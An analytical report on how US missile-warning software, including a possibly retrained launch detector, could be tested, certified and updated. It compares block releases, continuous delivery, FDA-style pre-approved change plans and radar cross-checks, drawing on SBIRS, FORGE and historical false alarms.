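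Block 20 is the clearest example of how long testing and approval take, apart from development. In 2016 DOT&E expected delivery in late 2018, and the contractor and the Air Force began joint testing on 5 December 2018, so development seems to have finished roughly on time. Dedicated operational testing ran from 8 April to 12 July 2019, and acceptance followed 48 days later. Testing and approval thus took almost nine months. They might have taken longer if the joint tests had not supplied data for 74% of the operational test measures, which DOT&E estimated saved 37 days of dedicated testing.

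The cause of the mobile ground system's delay is not public. The system replaced a mobile one that the military first developed in the 1960s, according to SatNews.

Approval therefore seems to take about nine to eleven months for a large block, while poor management, late satellites and unsettled requirements have added years. Abolishing certification would not have delivered 427M on time. But these figures may understate certification's effect on schedules, because a team that faces nine months of tests per release has a reason to put more into each release, and larger releases are harder to develop. None of the audits measured this indirect effect.

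### What slow releases cost

GAO found that NORAD had postponed 49 specific missile-warning requirements, with no date set, because the 427M computers lacked capacity. NORAD also spent nearly $3 million a year, almost a quarter of its software resources, on making the standard software work in real time. The choice of computers caused these problems, but a long replacement cycle prolonged them.

The software also became harder to change. Bowsher testified in 1985 that 427M "lacks a separation of functions" and that this made software changes very difficult. If the code that routes messages also affects the code that processes warnings, an engineer has to understand and retest both to change either. Parts were becoming obsolete too. The Pentagon had told Congress in 1982 that it would replace the computers by fiscal 1987, but by 1985 it expected the new equipment in 1992 at the earliest.

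Software with clean boundaries can stay fixed for years and still be easy to modify, so this entanglement is arguably a fault of the design, not of the frozen baseline. But engineers who rarely change a system have few chances to discover that its boundaries are bad. The Cheyenne Mountain Upgrade is an example. According to GAO, the Pentagon judged in 1998, the year the Air Force declared the upgrade operational, that some of its systems were poorly integrated and would not meet future needs, and that some components were becoming impossible to support.

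Old software can also delay the benefits of new sensors. The first SBIRS geostationary satellite carried a staring sensor, which can watch a chosen region continuously. Crews did not get its full benefit until Block 10 let them combine its data with the rest, more than five and a half years after launch. Space tracking had a similar problem. By 2006 one NORAD system was handling about 400,000 observations a day, 167% more than it was designed for, and operators were copying results back into it by hand.

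Baseline Release 23-1 replaced obsolete and vulnerable hardware but kept much of the older software, moving it onto virtual machines that imitate the computers the old programs expect. SatNews reported that this would also let engineers make cybersecurity updates without disrupting operations. The release went through a trial period even though its announcement claimed no improvement in detection.

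In the same announcement, an officer from the squadron that uses the system warned that rivals were rapidly fielding "more advanced and diverse missile capabilities". The squadron was then still using detection software that the Air Force had accepted in August 2019, unless an unannounced release had changed it. It used that software for another 17 months before it also began taking data from FORGE.

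## The case for continuous updates

Supporters of continuous updates would argue that delaying updates to warning software is itself dangerous. They would have engineers change the software in small steps, test each step automatically and release it as soon as it passes. Space Force officials have argued for this approach to the missile-warning ground system as a whole, and the Pentagon has designed a cybersecurity approval around it. No official appears to have argued publicly for continuously retraining a warning detector, so the case for doing that extends the officials' broader argument.

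### From commit to operation

A software factory is a team and toolchain that builds, tests and releases software in small, frequent, largely automated steps. The usual route, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Enterprise DevSecOps Fundamentals* (2021), is as follows:

1. A developer commits a change, which means saving it to the shared code repository.
2. If the code compiles, a second developer reviews it and can send it back.
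3. Automated tools test small pieces of the program, scan for security flaws and rerun old tests to see whether the change has broken anything.
4. The software moves to a test environment, where engineers can run it with the real hardware or a simulation of it.
5. It moves to an integration environment for operational, performance and user-acceptance tests.
6. The tools put the finished package in a store of released software, from which operators can install it.

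Continuous delivery can still let commanders decide when to install a release. A software factory could produce a new detector every week while the operating command installed one a year. But if commanders spend nine months on each decision, the factory's speed will make little difference.

The second step of this route works badly for retraining, because a reviewer cannot judge a new file of weights by reading it. Cloud.mil's *CI/CD Pipeline* lists machine learning among the kinds of software that need their own pipeline. The automated tests suit a learned detector better, because a computer can quickly rerun the detector on every recorded launch and list the negative flips. However, the tests cannot cover a missile that nobody has recorded.

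### What a continuous authority to operate requires

A fast pipeline is of little use if every release waits for a security decision. MeriTalk reported that many defence agencies have named obtaining an authority to operate as the longest step in developing and fielding software. A continuous authority to operate removes that wait. David McKeown, the Pentagon's senior information security officer, set the conditions for one in February 2022 in the Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)*.

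A team must monitor its system's security controls, automatically and in near real time where possible. It must also be able to respond to attacks as they happen, because scanning and patching are not enough. It must build its software on an approved pipeline design to reduce the risk of errors or tampering. The resulting approval has no expiry date, but officials can revoke it, for example after a security incident caused by poor practice. The system can then fall back on its ordinary authority to operate.

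The Department of Defense's *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* requires applicants to have an existing authority to operate with no "high" or "very high" risk findings. Outside specialists must try to break into the system at least once a year, and the team must keep a list of every software component to check against new vulnerabilities. The approval can cover a software factory that delivers into a weapon system with its own authority. One example is the Forge, a factory that supplies Navy ships and is separate from the missile-warning system of the same name.

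These criteria concern security and the way a team works, and none sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum number of false alarms. The Department of Defense does expect the pipeline to show the approving official that functional and operational tests have run and passed. But someone who knows missiles still has to decide which launches to include in those tests, which future missiles to simulate and how many misses to allow. A team could therefore receive a continuous authority to operate with excellent detection tests or with almost none.

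The Pentagon has since made the continuous approach more central. It announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct on 24 September 2025, according to Friedman's *Pentagon launches new cyber risk management approach focused on speed, continuous monitoring* (2025). MeriTalk reported that the construct replaces the Risk Management Framework and has five phases, from design to operation. The Department of Defense's *DOD CIO Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* lists continuous monitoring and cybersecurity assessments among the construct's ten tenets. In GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*, Navy IT official Shery Thomas said the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval. The Department of Defense's online library still includes the 2022 memo, along with a newer one on accelerating secure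 software.

An executive order in April 2025, two Pentagon memos that November and the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 also promoted faster weapons acquisition. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) found that major programmes still took more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and that earlier reforms with the same aim had not ended slow, linear development. The order, memos and act do not appear to change operational acceptance or ITW/AA certification.

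### Why small changes could be safer

The first argument for continuous updates is that they make faults easier to find. Suppose a block upgrade contains 40 changes and the new version starts losing messages. If one change is the cause, engineers can remove half of the changes, retest and keep halving, which takes up to six rounds. If two changes cause the fault only in combination, there are 780 possible pairs. A team that releases one change at a time can suspect the latest change first, and operators can return to the previous version while engineers investigate.

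Going back to the old version depends on somebody noticing the fault. Crews would probably spot a run of false alarms quickly. But a detector that could no longer recognise a rarely flown missile would look normal until somebody launched one, so being able to reverse an update protects better against false alarms than against missed detections.

The second argument is that old software becomes less secure as attackers learn about flaws in the operating systems and libraries it depends on, even though the certified baseline may stay the same for years. This is a good reason to update the computers and supporting software often, but a weaker reason to update the detector. Baseline Release 23-1, the 2024 release that moved old SBIRS programs onto virtual machines, was an attempt to handle the two separately. The separation is imperfect because a new mathematical library can slightly change a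 detector's scores, so engineers would still have to retest the detector.

The third argument is that threats change faster than block upgrades arrive. If a new missile appears at a random time and engineers have a fix immediately, the fix waits on average half the interval between releases for the next one to begin testing, and then waits for testing and approval. For that second wait, the table uses the roughly nine months that Block 20, the 2019 SBIRS ground release, took.

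| Pattern of releases | Months between releases | Months of testing and approval | Average wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 20 to Baseline Release 23-1 | 56 | 9 | 37 |
| Block 10 to Block 20 | 33 | 9 | 25.5 |
| The first two FORGE releases | 17 | 9 | 17.5 |
| Quarterly, same testing | 3 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Quarterly, faster testing | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

Compared with the 33-month pattern, quarterly releases would save 15 months even if testing took as long as it does now. But three releases would be in testing at once, so the test centre would need far more people, and crews would have to learn a new version every three months. Cutting testing to one month would save another eight months, but critics would worry about this step most.

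Continuous updates would give each version a shorter record of false alarms. Supporters could argue that the detector's earlier record still counts if a change affects only a display, but that argument does not apply to retraining, which changes the detector itself.

For ordinary code, the risk comes mostly from the individual changes, so 40 changes carry about the same total risk whether engineers release them together or separately. But each retraining puts the whole detector at risk. If each retraining had a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one such fault in ten years would be 33% with quarterly retraining and 4% with retraining every two and a half years.

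That comparison makes frequent retraining look worse than it is, because each fault would last for less time. If each retraining started afresh, a faulty detector would be in service about 1% of the time on either schedule. The danger is that quarterly tests would be less thorough. If they let through 3% of faulty versions instead of 1%, the warning system would spend three times as long with a faulty detector. Whether frequent retraining is worth it therefore depends on how much testing the military can automate without making it weaker, and no public data show this for missile warning.

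### FORGE

The Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), which is replacing the SBIRS ground system, is the closest thing to a trial of this approach in missile warning. It has four parts: a framework of hardware and basic software, the data processing that runs on it, command and control of the satellites, and relay ground stations. The government owns the architecture, and different companies can supply the parts. Raytheon led work on the framework, SciTec wrote the processing software, and BAE Systems is developing command and control. SciTec (2025) contrasts FORGE's use of competing prototypes with buying a whole system from one vendor.

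NORAD's old computer system, 427M, was hard to modify because its functions were not separated. FORGE addresses this weakness by separating the framework from processing, so in principle engineers can replace a processing program without rebuilding everything underneath. The design also assumes constant change. Lieutenant Colonel Dan Groller, who leads the FORGE programme, says in Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that it is "hard to quantify 'done'" because new sensors keep arriving.

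In March 2025, Colonel Rob Davis, the executive in charge of the Space Force's sensing programmes, promised upgrades once or a couple of times a year, according to DefenseScoop's *Space Force embraces incremental approach to fielding new missile warning ground segment* (2025). He gave cybersecurity as the most important reason for delivering the framework early. FORGE's first two releases were further apart than he promised:

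| Date | Step | Months since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Space Force signs the first contract, for the data-processing framework | – |
| April 2024 | Operators accept the framework and its hardware | 44 |
| 23 September 2025 | Operators accept SciTec's processing software | 17 |

The 17-month gap is about half the shortest interval between the major SBIRS ground releases, but still longer than a year. It is also only one interval, between deliveries of different parts of a system rather than successive versions of the same software. There appears to have been no public notice of a third acceptance in the next 12 months.

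The 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted both deliveries. Its battlespace awareness centre in Colorado supplies information on events in regional conflicts. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which performs what Sodders calls the "no-fail" mission around the clock, was due to start using FORGE by early 2027. Space Operations Command described the 11th as its first unit to use FORGE, although DefenseScoop had reported six months earlier that the framework was already operational at the 2nd, 8th and 11th squadrons. The command is probably the better authority because it operates the system. If it is right, the Space Force has mostly tried out incremental releases where an error would do less damage than in the warning of a nuclear attack on the United States.

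Major Peter Spittler, the 11th squadron's director of operations, credited the second release with more accurate reporting and faster development, and Groller said that it detected threats sooner and tracked them for longer, according to Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm. The command published no test figures with these claims, so outsiders cannot check whether the software finds dim missiles better than Block 20 does or raises more false alarms.

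Modern methods did not prevent delays to FORGE, the ground system for the Next-Gen OPIR satellites. One of GAO's early reviews warned that the system might not be ready when the first satellite arrived, according to Defense Daily. In 2023 GAO found that key parts might not be ready until after 2025, DefenseScoop reported. The Space Force split the programme into smaller pieces that year after trouble with its complexity. It also paid for an interim ground system so that the new satellites would not depend entirely on FORGE. Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) called the programme "long-troubled" and reported that officials expected its command-and-control part to be fully working in 2028.

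The satellites were also late, which has hidden some of the effect. GAO found that the first satellite was complete in January 2026, four months behind plan, and would launch no earlier than October, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026). The cost of its sensor payload had risen by about $340 million, partly because of complex software. That software is not part of FORGE, but crews gain nothing from the new sensor or the new ground software until both work.

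FORGE is also gaining connections to other systems. In April 2026 Kratos, a defence contractor, won $446.8 million to build ground systems for the medium-orbit warning satellites, which must link to FORGE, according to *Ground system for missile warning satellites to be supplied* (Taylor, 2026). *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the company has since completed its review of the system's requirements. Space Systems Command has also awarded a follow-on processing contract meant to deliver responses to new threats faster, according to its *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award*. Testers must check each added link when the software on either side changes.

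So far, FORGE is better evidence for modular design than for continuous release. Splitting the programme into parts let the Space Force put some of them into service while others were years from completion. FORGE has not yet shown that the Space Force can update a missile detector every few months.

### Delivery before assured performance

An internal Space Force report dated 16 January 2026 describes what can go wrong when a missile-warning programme prioritises speed. Major General Stephen Purdy, then the Air Force's acting head of space acquisition, signed it. The Space Force has not released the report, but Bloomberg saw a copy, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's account as *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*.

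The Space Development Agency applies a version of continuous updating to hardware, its satellites in low orbit. According to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), which covers these satellites and not FORGE, the agency plans to award contracts for a new batch every two years and replace each batch roughly five years after launch. The report urged the agency to be more realistic and open about its risks.

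The internal report ranked the programme among the Space Force's "lowest-performing" in 2025. It blamed hardware delays, trouble integrating software, and a strategy that "prioritises delivery to operations over assured performance". It concluded that together these problems made it highly likely that crews would discover mission-critical defects only once the satellites were in orbit. The report also called the programme revolutionary and judged that the contractors were addressing the causes of poor performance.

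The agency replied that it had ordered a pause in 2025, partly to apply lessons from its first satellites. Supporters of frequent releases could fairly point out that the purpose of building in batches is to learn from the early ones. The pause also suggests that the agency was willing to slow down when it found problems.

The report is weaker evidence against continuous software updates than its language suggests, because engineers can reinstall an old version of a detector but cannot bring a satellite down for repair. Its criticism of incentives applies better to software. If managers judge a team by how often it delivers, the team has a reason to treat testing as an obstacle, and outsiders would notice a late release long before they noticed that the software had failed to detect a missile.

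### The Air Force's compromise for nuclear systems

In August 2022 the Department of the Air Force added an attachment on continuous delivery to its surety manual, which probably does not bind warning software. The attachment bars continuous delivery for nuclear critical software but allows it for other software in the same weapon system.

The ban exists because continuous delivery relies only on tests by the developer and the programme office, whereas the surety rules require a separate team to verify nuclear critical software. The Air Force concluded that continuous delivery to operational units would bypass that team. It added that civil aviation regulators and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also rely on independent verification for software that affects safety.

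For the remaining software, a programme must show that frequent changes cannot affect the critical part:

- The critical software must run on a separate processor, or in memory that the operating system keeps separate.
- It must not accept data or commands from continuously updated software.
- Status information may flow only outward. The critical software must send it automatically and not in response to a request, over a link that physically works in one direction.
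- The continuously updated software must not be able to decrypt critical signals.
- Automated regression tests must run on every release and cover each interface and each piece of shared hardware.

Independent verifiers review the design, the release process and the testing process, but they do not have to check every later update. If they and the Air Force Safety Center are satisfied, the Safety Center should let the programme update the non-critical software regularly without certifying each version. The manual also tells programmes to add resources to make regression tests run faster, rather than cut tests to meet a deadline.

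On a bomber, for example, the software that controls a bomb can send its status to a cockpit display. Engineers can update the display often because it sends nothing back. Even a badly faulty display could not send the bomb an arming signal, although it could mislead the crew.

### Why a detector does not fit that pattern

In a warning system, data flow from the detector to the national assessment of whether an attack is under way, which is the part that most needs protection. If the assessment system rejected data from continuously updated software, a continuously updated detector could not warn anybody.

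Engineers could allow one narrow inward link, with a fixed message format and a checker that rejects anything malformed. This would stop many software errors and some cyberattacks from spreading, but the most dangerous errors would get through even if the partition worked as intended. A false report of twenty missiles can be correctly formatted, and so can a message that mistakes a long-range missile for a short-range one. A missed launch produces no message to check.

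Supporters could answer that crews, radar and an assessment conference already check a detector's report before any decision, which gives some of the protection that a partition gives in a weapon. A critical signal, by contrast, can act on a weapon directly. But human checks, unlike automated regression tests, are made in minutes and under stress. They also cannot recover the time lost when a detector reports late.

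Some software around the detector could still follow the Air Force's pattern. Analysis tools, training systems and displays outside the warning chain could take a one-way copy of the detector's output, and engineers could update them as often as they liked. Frequent updates would be harder to justify for a display that the warning crew relies on, because it affects what the crew passes on.

The Air Force's rules may also weaken the security argument for continuous updates. FORGE's processing software runs on top of the framework in containers, which package programs separately but normally share the core of one operating system. If the operating system enforces the partition that protects the detector, it probably belongs on the protected side, and patches to it would also need independent checks. Under a strict reading of the rules, engineers could then use continuous delivery for neither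 the operating system nor the detector, although fixing old security holes and detecting new missiles were the two main reasons for wanting it.

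## The case for staged updates within limits approved in advance

Supporters of staged updates want the slow part of certification done in advance. The certifying command would approve a written plan once, listing the changes engineers may make to the detector, the tests each change must pass and the results that count as a pass. A retrained detector that complied with the plan could then replace the certified baseline without full recertification. Any other change would still require full recertification.

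Nobody appears to have publicly proposed staged updates within pre-approved limits for nuclear attack warning software. The Air Force's rules on continuous delivery allow something similar for the less critical software in nuclear weapon systems. Medicine has a more complete model, and the main objection to that model also comes from medicine.

### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before companies can sell them. It historically approved only learned software that stayed fixed afterwards, so a company that retrained its software on more scans often had to apply again. The FDA floated an alternative in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a company should submit. The FDA (2025) has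 since issued an August 2025 edition with the same three parts:

1. **A description of modifications.** The company lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often it expects to update, whether people or software will make the change, and whether every device will get the same version.
2. **A modification protocol.** The company explains how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release it. It fixes the pass marks in advance and ties each listed change to a particular test.
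3. **An impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

If the FDA authorises a company's plan for future changes along with the device, the company can make the listed changes without asking again. A typical change is retraining on new data of the same kind. A plan may also cover accepting images from a new model of scanner, which is similar to connecting a warning detector to a new infrared satellite. The FDA recommends that companies list only a few specific changes that they can test.

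Several kinds of change stay outside the plan:

- The company cannot use it for a significant change that it did not list, or for a listed change that it makes or tests in some other way.
- It cannot change the device's intended use, and the FDA thinks it could rarely judge in advance a change to the conditions or patients that the device is for.
- It generally needs a new authorisation to change the plan itself, so it cannot quietly lower a pass mark that a new version has failed.

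If a company departs from its plan, its device may no longer be legal to sell. The FDA can seek to have such devices seized.

Of the 168 machine-learning medical devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (about 17%) had a plan for updates approved in advance, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. No count for 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. The share among all authorised devices is probably lower, because many were authorised before the 2022 law. There were more than 1,247 authorised devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

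Companies that have a plan also may not have used it. The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, has used its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated software had to meet the original device's statistical targets on patients who were not in the training data. It also had to do no worse than the previous version, within a set margin, in each subgroup of patients.

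The European Union's AI Act contains a comparable exemption for changes that a provider defined at its first assessment. The Act does not make clear how detailed that definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

### Stages for a warning detector

A plan for a warning detector would need to list the permitted changes and the sequence of stages for each new version. The sequence below is a reconstruction, since no public document sets one out for attack warning.

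| Stage | Entry test | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline regression test.** Independent testers run the candidate on stored launches, simulated launches and recorded clutter. | The change is on the approved list, and engineers have fixed the weights and logged the training data. | Reject the candidate if any measure falls below its limit, or if it misses a launch on a "must catch" list. |
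| **Shadow mode.** The candidate runs on live data, and nobody acts on its output. | The candidate has met every offline limit. | Stop if false alarms pass a set number, or if engineers can't explain a disagreement with the certified detector. |
| **Advisory display.** The warning crew sees the candidate's reports, marked as unofficial. | The candidate has run for a set time and seen a set number of real launches. | Stop if the display confuses or delays the crew, or if the candidate breaks a shadow-mode limit. |
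| **Authority.** The candidate's reports go forward as warnings, while the old detector runs in the background. | Independent testers confirm the results, and the operating command signs. | Switch back if false alarms pass the limit, or if the new detector misses a launch that the old one or a radar reported. |
| **Rollback.** Operators put the old version back in charge. | A limit in the authority stage has tripped, and the old version has passed a quick check. | End the rollback only when engineers have found the cause and a corrected version has gone through every stage. |

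The plan would have to include the numbers before testing begins. If a team could end shadow mode whenever the results looked good, a poor detector would have many chances to pass by luck. The "must catch" list guards against updates that miss events the previous version detected. A period without alarms in shadow mode is much weaker evidence about missed launches than about false alarms.

During the advisory stage, the candidate may report a launch that the certified detector doesn't. If the crew must ignore the report, they may miss a real attack, but letting them pass it on gives the candidate some authority before its final approval. A workable rule might let the crew use the report only as a reason to check the raw data and the radars more closely. Even that would take their attention during the minutes when they have least to spare, so the plan would probably need to let a commander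 switch off the advisory display.

Rollback requires engineers to keep the old detector working with patched operating systems and new satellite data. If they only store a copy, they may find in an emergency that it no longer runs. They could instead keep it running in the background and compare its output with the new detector's, which would also help them notice faults. After a rollback, operators would lose whatever ability to see new missiles had justified the update.

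If the offline test took two weeks, shadow mode three months and the advisory stage one month, a new version would reach the authority stage in about four and a half months, half the time that testing and approval took for SBIRS Block 20. Staged updates would save time by not repeating the rest of the process, such as crew trials of unchanged displays and reviews of unchanged code.

The authority would also have to decide whether the plan covers new types of missile, which are the most important reason to update. Under the FDA's approach, a company's plan may include retraining a device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers. By analogy, if the detector were approved to report any ballistic missile, one with a dimmer booster would be a new subgroup. A glide vehicle would more likely be a new use, at least for the software that predicts where it will land. But reading the plan broadly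 makes its limits harder to test. A detector that catches all ten recorded launches of a new missile could still, at 95% confidence, miss as many as one launch in four.

### Where the medical comparison fails

Hospitals constantly treat patients whose diagnoses doctors eventually confirm, so a company can keep checking whether its device was right. The warning system has no data from real attacks, but it does have data from foreign test flights and space launches, which show whether the detector can find a single rocket on an ordinary day.

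Even for ordinary launches, testing against a tight limit takes a lot of data. Suppose a plan lets a new detector catch at most one percentage point fewer launches than the old one. Suppose the two are in fact equally good but disagree on 2% of launches, half in each direction. Testers who accept a 5% risk of passing a detector that is a full point worse would need about 1,240 launches to have an 80% chance of passing this one. An archive or simulations could supply that many, but for a missile that a state has flown five times, nearly all the evidence would be simulated.

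Predictions can be hard to check in medicine as well. For one blood test for early cancer detection, the developers compare the results with diagnoses that doctors make within 30 months, and the result itself may change what doctors do. The developers still get outcome data, though it is slow and imperfect.

A company could also limit the harm from a bad version of a hospital device by updating it at a few sites first. There is only one national warning system, but the Space Force has a partial substitute for those sites in the squadron that reports on regional conflicts, which received FORGE first. The Space Force could use a detector there before using it to warn of an attack on North America. The detector's record would be more informative about short-range missiles than about intercontinental ones.

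### Bio-creep

The main statistical objection is that many small, acceptable losses can add up to a large one. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. A new drug may be approved if it is shown to be not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the one before it, the last may barely work.

If a plan accepts any new version that is at most one percentage point worse than the version before, a detector that catches 98 launches in 100 could catch only 88 after ten updates. Missed launches would rise from 2 in 100 to 12, though no single step would look alarming. Real updates would not all make detection worse, and most engineers are trying to improve it. The loss could still happen by accident, for instance if each round of retraining concentrated on new missiles and slightly weakened detection of old ones.

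*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the problem for a medical classifier. It measured sensitivity, the share of real cases the software catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it correctly clears. A new version passed if neither measure was more than five points worse than before and at least one was better. The simulated company kept offering versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse.

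When each version only had to match the one before, the approval rule allowed about ten versions, counting the original. Sensitivity fell from 79% to under 72%, and specificity fell by nearly as much, although every approved version had seemed better in some way.

One remedy is to compare each candidate with the original certified baseline. In the ten-update example, the first update would pass at 97 launches in 100, and the second would fail at 96. US law has a similar rule for companies that seek clearance for a new medical device by comparing it with one already on sale. They must use the version that the FDA authorised, not one updated under a plan, unless the FDA has cleared the updated version in a later submission.

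But Feng and colleagues found that comparing only with the original fails in another way. In a second simulation, the candidates improved for a while and then swung between better and worse. The rule approved 43 versions and performed much like a policy of approving everything, because the original was so weak that nearly any later version could beat it. Suppose updates raise the number of launches a warning detector catches from 90 in 100 to 97. A rule tied to the original would still accept a version that caught 89, which would erase all the progress.

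Testers can compare each candidate with every version approved so far, so that the minimum acceptable score rises whenever the detector improves. With a one-point margin, once a version has reached 97, no later version below 96 should be approved. This would be fairly easy for missile warning, since testers could store the old versions and run them all on the same launches.

### A budget for errors

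Testers can also approve a bad version because it happened to do well on the launches they used. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a version that is really outside the margin, and ten such versions are tested, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

Feng and colleagues therefore set a budget for the whole series of tests. Each test uses part of it, and the tests within a moving window of time cannot together use more than a fixed total. A test's share returns to the budget once the test drops out of the window. In the simulations, the budget allowed an average of 0.2 bad approvals over 15 rounds. In a second version of the scheme, a company gains extra budget when it shows that a new model is clearly better than the last benchmark.

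A budget makes each test harder to pass. To keep the total risk near 5% over ten updates, testers could allow 0.5% for each. In the earlier example, they would then need about 2,340 launches instead of about 1,240.

The same simulations are also supporters' best evidence for controlled updates. In a run where the developer retrained on a growing dataset, a model that never changed caught 57% of cases. Approving every update raised that to about 96%. The budget rule reached about 95% with only two or three approved updates, though it improved more slowly. If warning detectors behaved like this, a few well-tested updates would provide most of the benefit.

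The guarantee may not hold for warning software because it assumes that testers use fresh data collected after the engineers submit the candidate version. Warning testers would mostly reuse an archive of launches, and engineers would gradually learn what is in it, even if they were told only which versions passed. Holding back a secret set of launches helps, but each use reveals a little about its contents, and new launches of a particular missile are infrequent.

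The other assumption is that the cases stay much the same over time. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues repeatedly changed how old and new versions ranked, so that a worse version could look better for a while, and their budget rule approved bad updates. On average the approved models were about 2.5 points worse than the untouched original, and by the end they were 14 points worse. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), examines how to design approval rules that can cope with changing data. Foreign missile development is an especially bad kind of change because a rival can choose missiles that the detector handles poorly.

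Feng and colleagues suggested that human experts do a full analysis every couple of years and that the automatic rule handle the updates in between, because over an unlimited period the error budget would either run out or block good updates. For attack warning, that would mean frequent small releases between full recertifications, and each recertification would reset the baseline and the error budget. A two-year cycle would be shorter than the 33 months between SBIRS Block 10 and Block 20, so the plan would add to the test centre's work before it saved any.

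### What Pentagon guidance requires for retrained models

The most relevant rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024 and covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems. Programme managers must decide in advance which events after fielding will trigger new tests. Test plans must state when, how and how often a team trains its models, and what regression tests follow. Testers must keep some data that the developers never see, and that set should grow over time. Testers must also support ways to detect changes in the incoming data, and to revert to an earlier version or a safer mode if the system performs badly.

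These are many of the parts a staged plan would need, but the manual includes no margin for acceptable loss, no limit on total error across a series of updates and no exemption for changes that an authority approved beforehand. A team could follow every rule in it and still compare each version only with the one before it.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that rapid changes make it harder to generalise from any one test. It recommends involving testers from the start of development and continuing evaluation as the model changes. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers continuous testing and certification for particular tasks, as well as runtime assurance, in which a simpler,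 trusted program monitors a complex one and can take over from it. In a warning system, the old certified detector could be the trusted program. The department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

The 2024 manual probably covers nuclear attack warning, though only in general terms. It applies to AI-enabled systems that the Pentagon buys through its normal acquisition process, including secret ones, and names missile defence, but not attack warning, as a further example. A learned warning detector bought this way would therefore seem to need the tests that the manual describes. But those tests inform operational acceptance and ITW/AA certification rather than replace them, so the commands would still have to agree to approve an update plan instead of each version. Whether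 they have a classified policy on retrained detectors is not public.

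## The case for relying on a second kind of sensor

Supporters of this position would tolerate an ageing infrared detector because officers check its reports against radar before anyone advises the president. They argue that if the infrared software misses a new missile, the radars should still find it, so the military does not need to rush recertification.

No official appears to have publicly defended slow updates on these grounds, so the case has to rest on the network's design and its past false alarms. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated some of those alarms, called dual phenomenology, the use of two different kinds of sensor, a "fundamental and critical design feature" that gave officers a cross-check on ambiguous data.

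### Different sensors make different mistakes

In 1960 an early-warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An infrared launch detector should not have given the same false alarm, because the moon has no exhaust plume. In 1983 a Soviet warning satellite gave a false alarm because of sunlight reflected off clouds, which should not have affected a radar.

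The best example of one kind of sensor correcting the other may be a Russian false alarm in January 1995, when radars detected a Norwegian-American research rocket launched to study the Northern Lights. According to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, its fourth stage rose above the radar horizon at about the speed and height of a US Trident submarine missile, and it shed its nosecone at a similar height. But Russian satellites watching the US land-based missile fields showed no launches there. Forden and colleagues think this probably helped persuade Russian leaders that no coordinated attack was coming. The satellites could not rule out an attack by submarines, which may be why the leaders tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

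Radar can also correct an infrared detector that picks up a new missile but misidentifies its type. Once the engines have stopped, a radar can measure an ordinary warhead's position and speed directly, so the type no longer matters much for predicting where it will land. An outdated infrared detector might therefore give the wrong target at first, and the radars would correct it some minutes later.

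### What officers checked in 1979 and 1980

In the eighteen months to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine missile display conferences (the first level of review), or nearly seven a day. They held another 147 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. Hart and Goldwater reported that only four events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and none led to a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

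On 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, was on the conference call and described it the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The Pentagon's duty officer considered raising the alert another level but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom's memo does not mention satellites, so the check relied on a second sensor of the same kind and the predicted time of impact.

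The check worked as designed on 9 November 1979, after simulated attack data got into NORAD's live computer. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the radars detected no missiles and the warning satellites detected no launches, though both were working. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received data directly from the sensors. They noticed the mismatch within a minute and formally judged the attack false in under six. By then the military had launched fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

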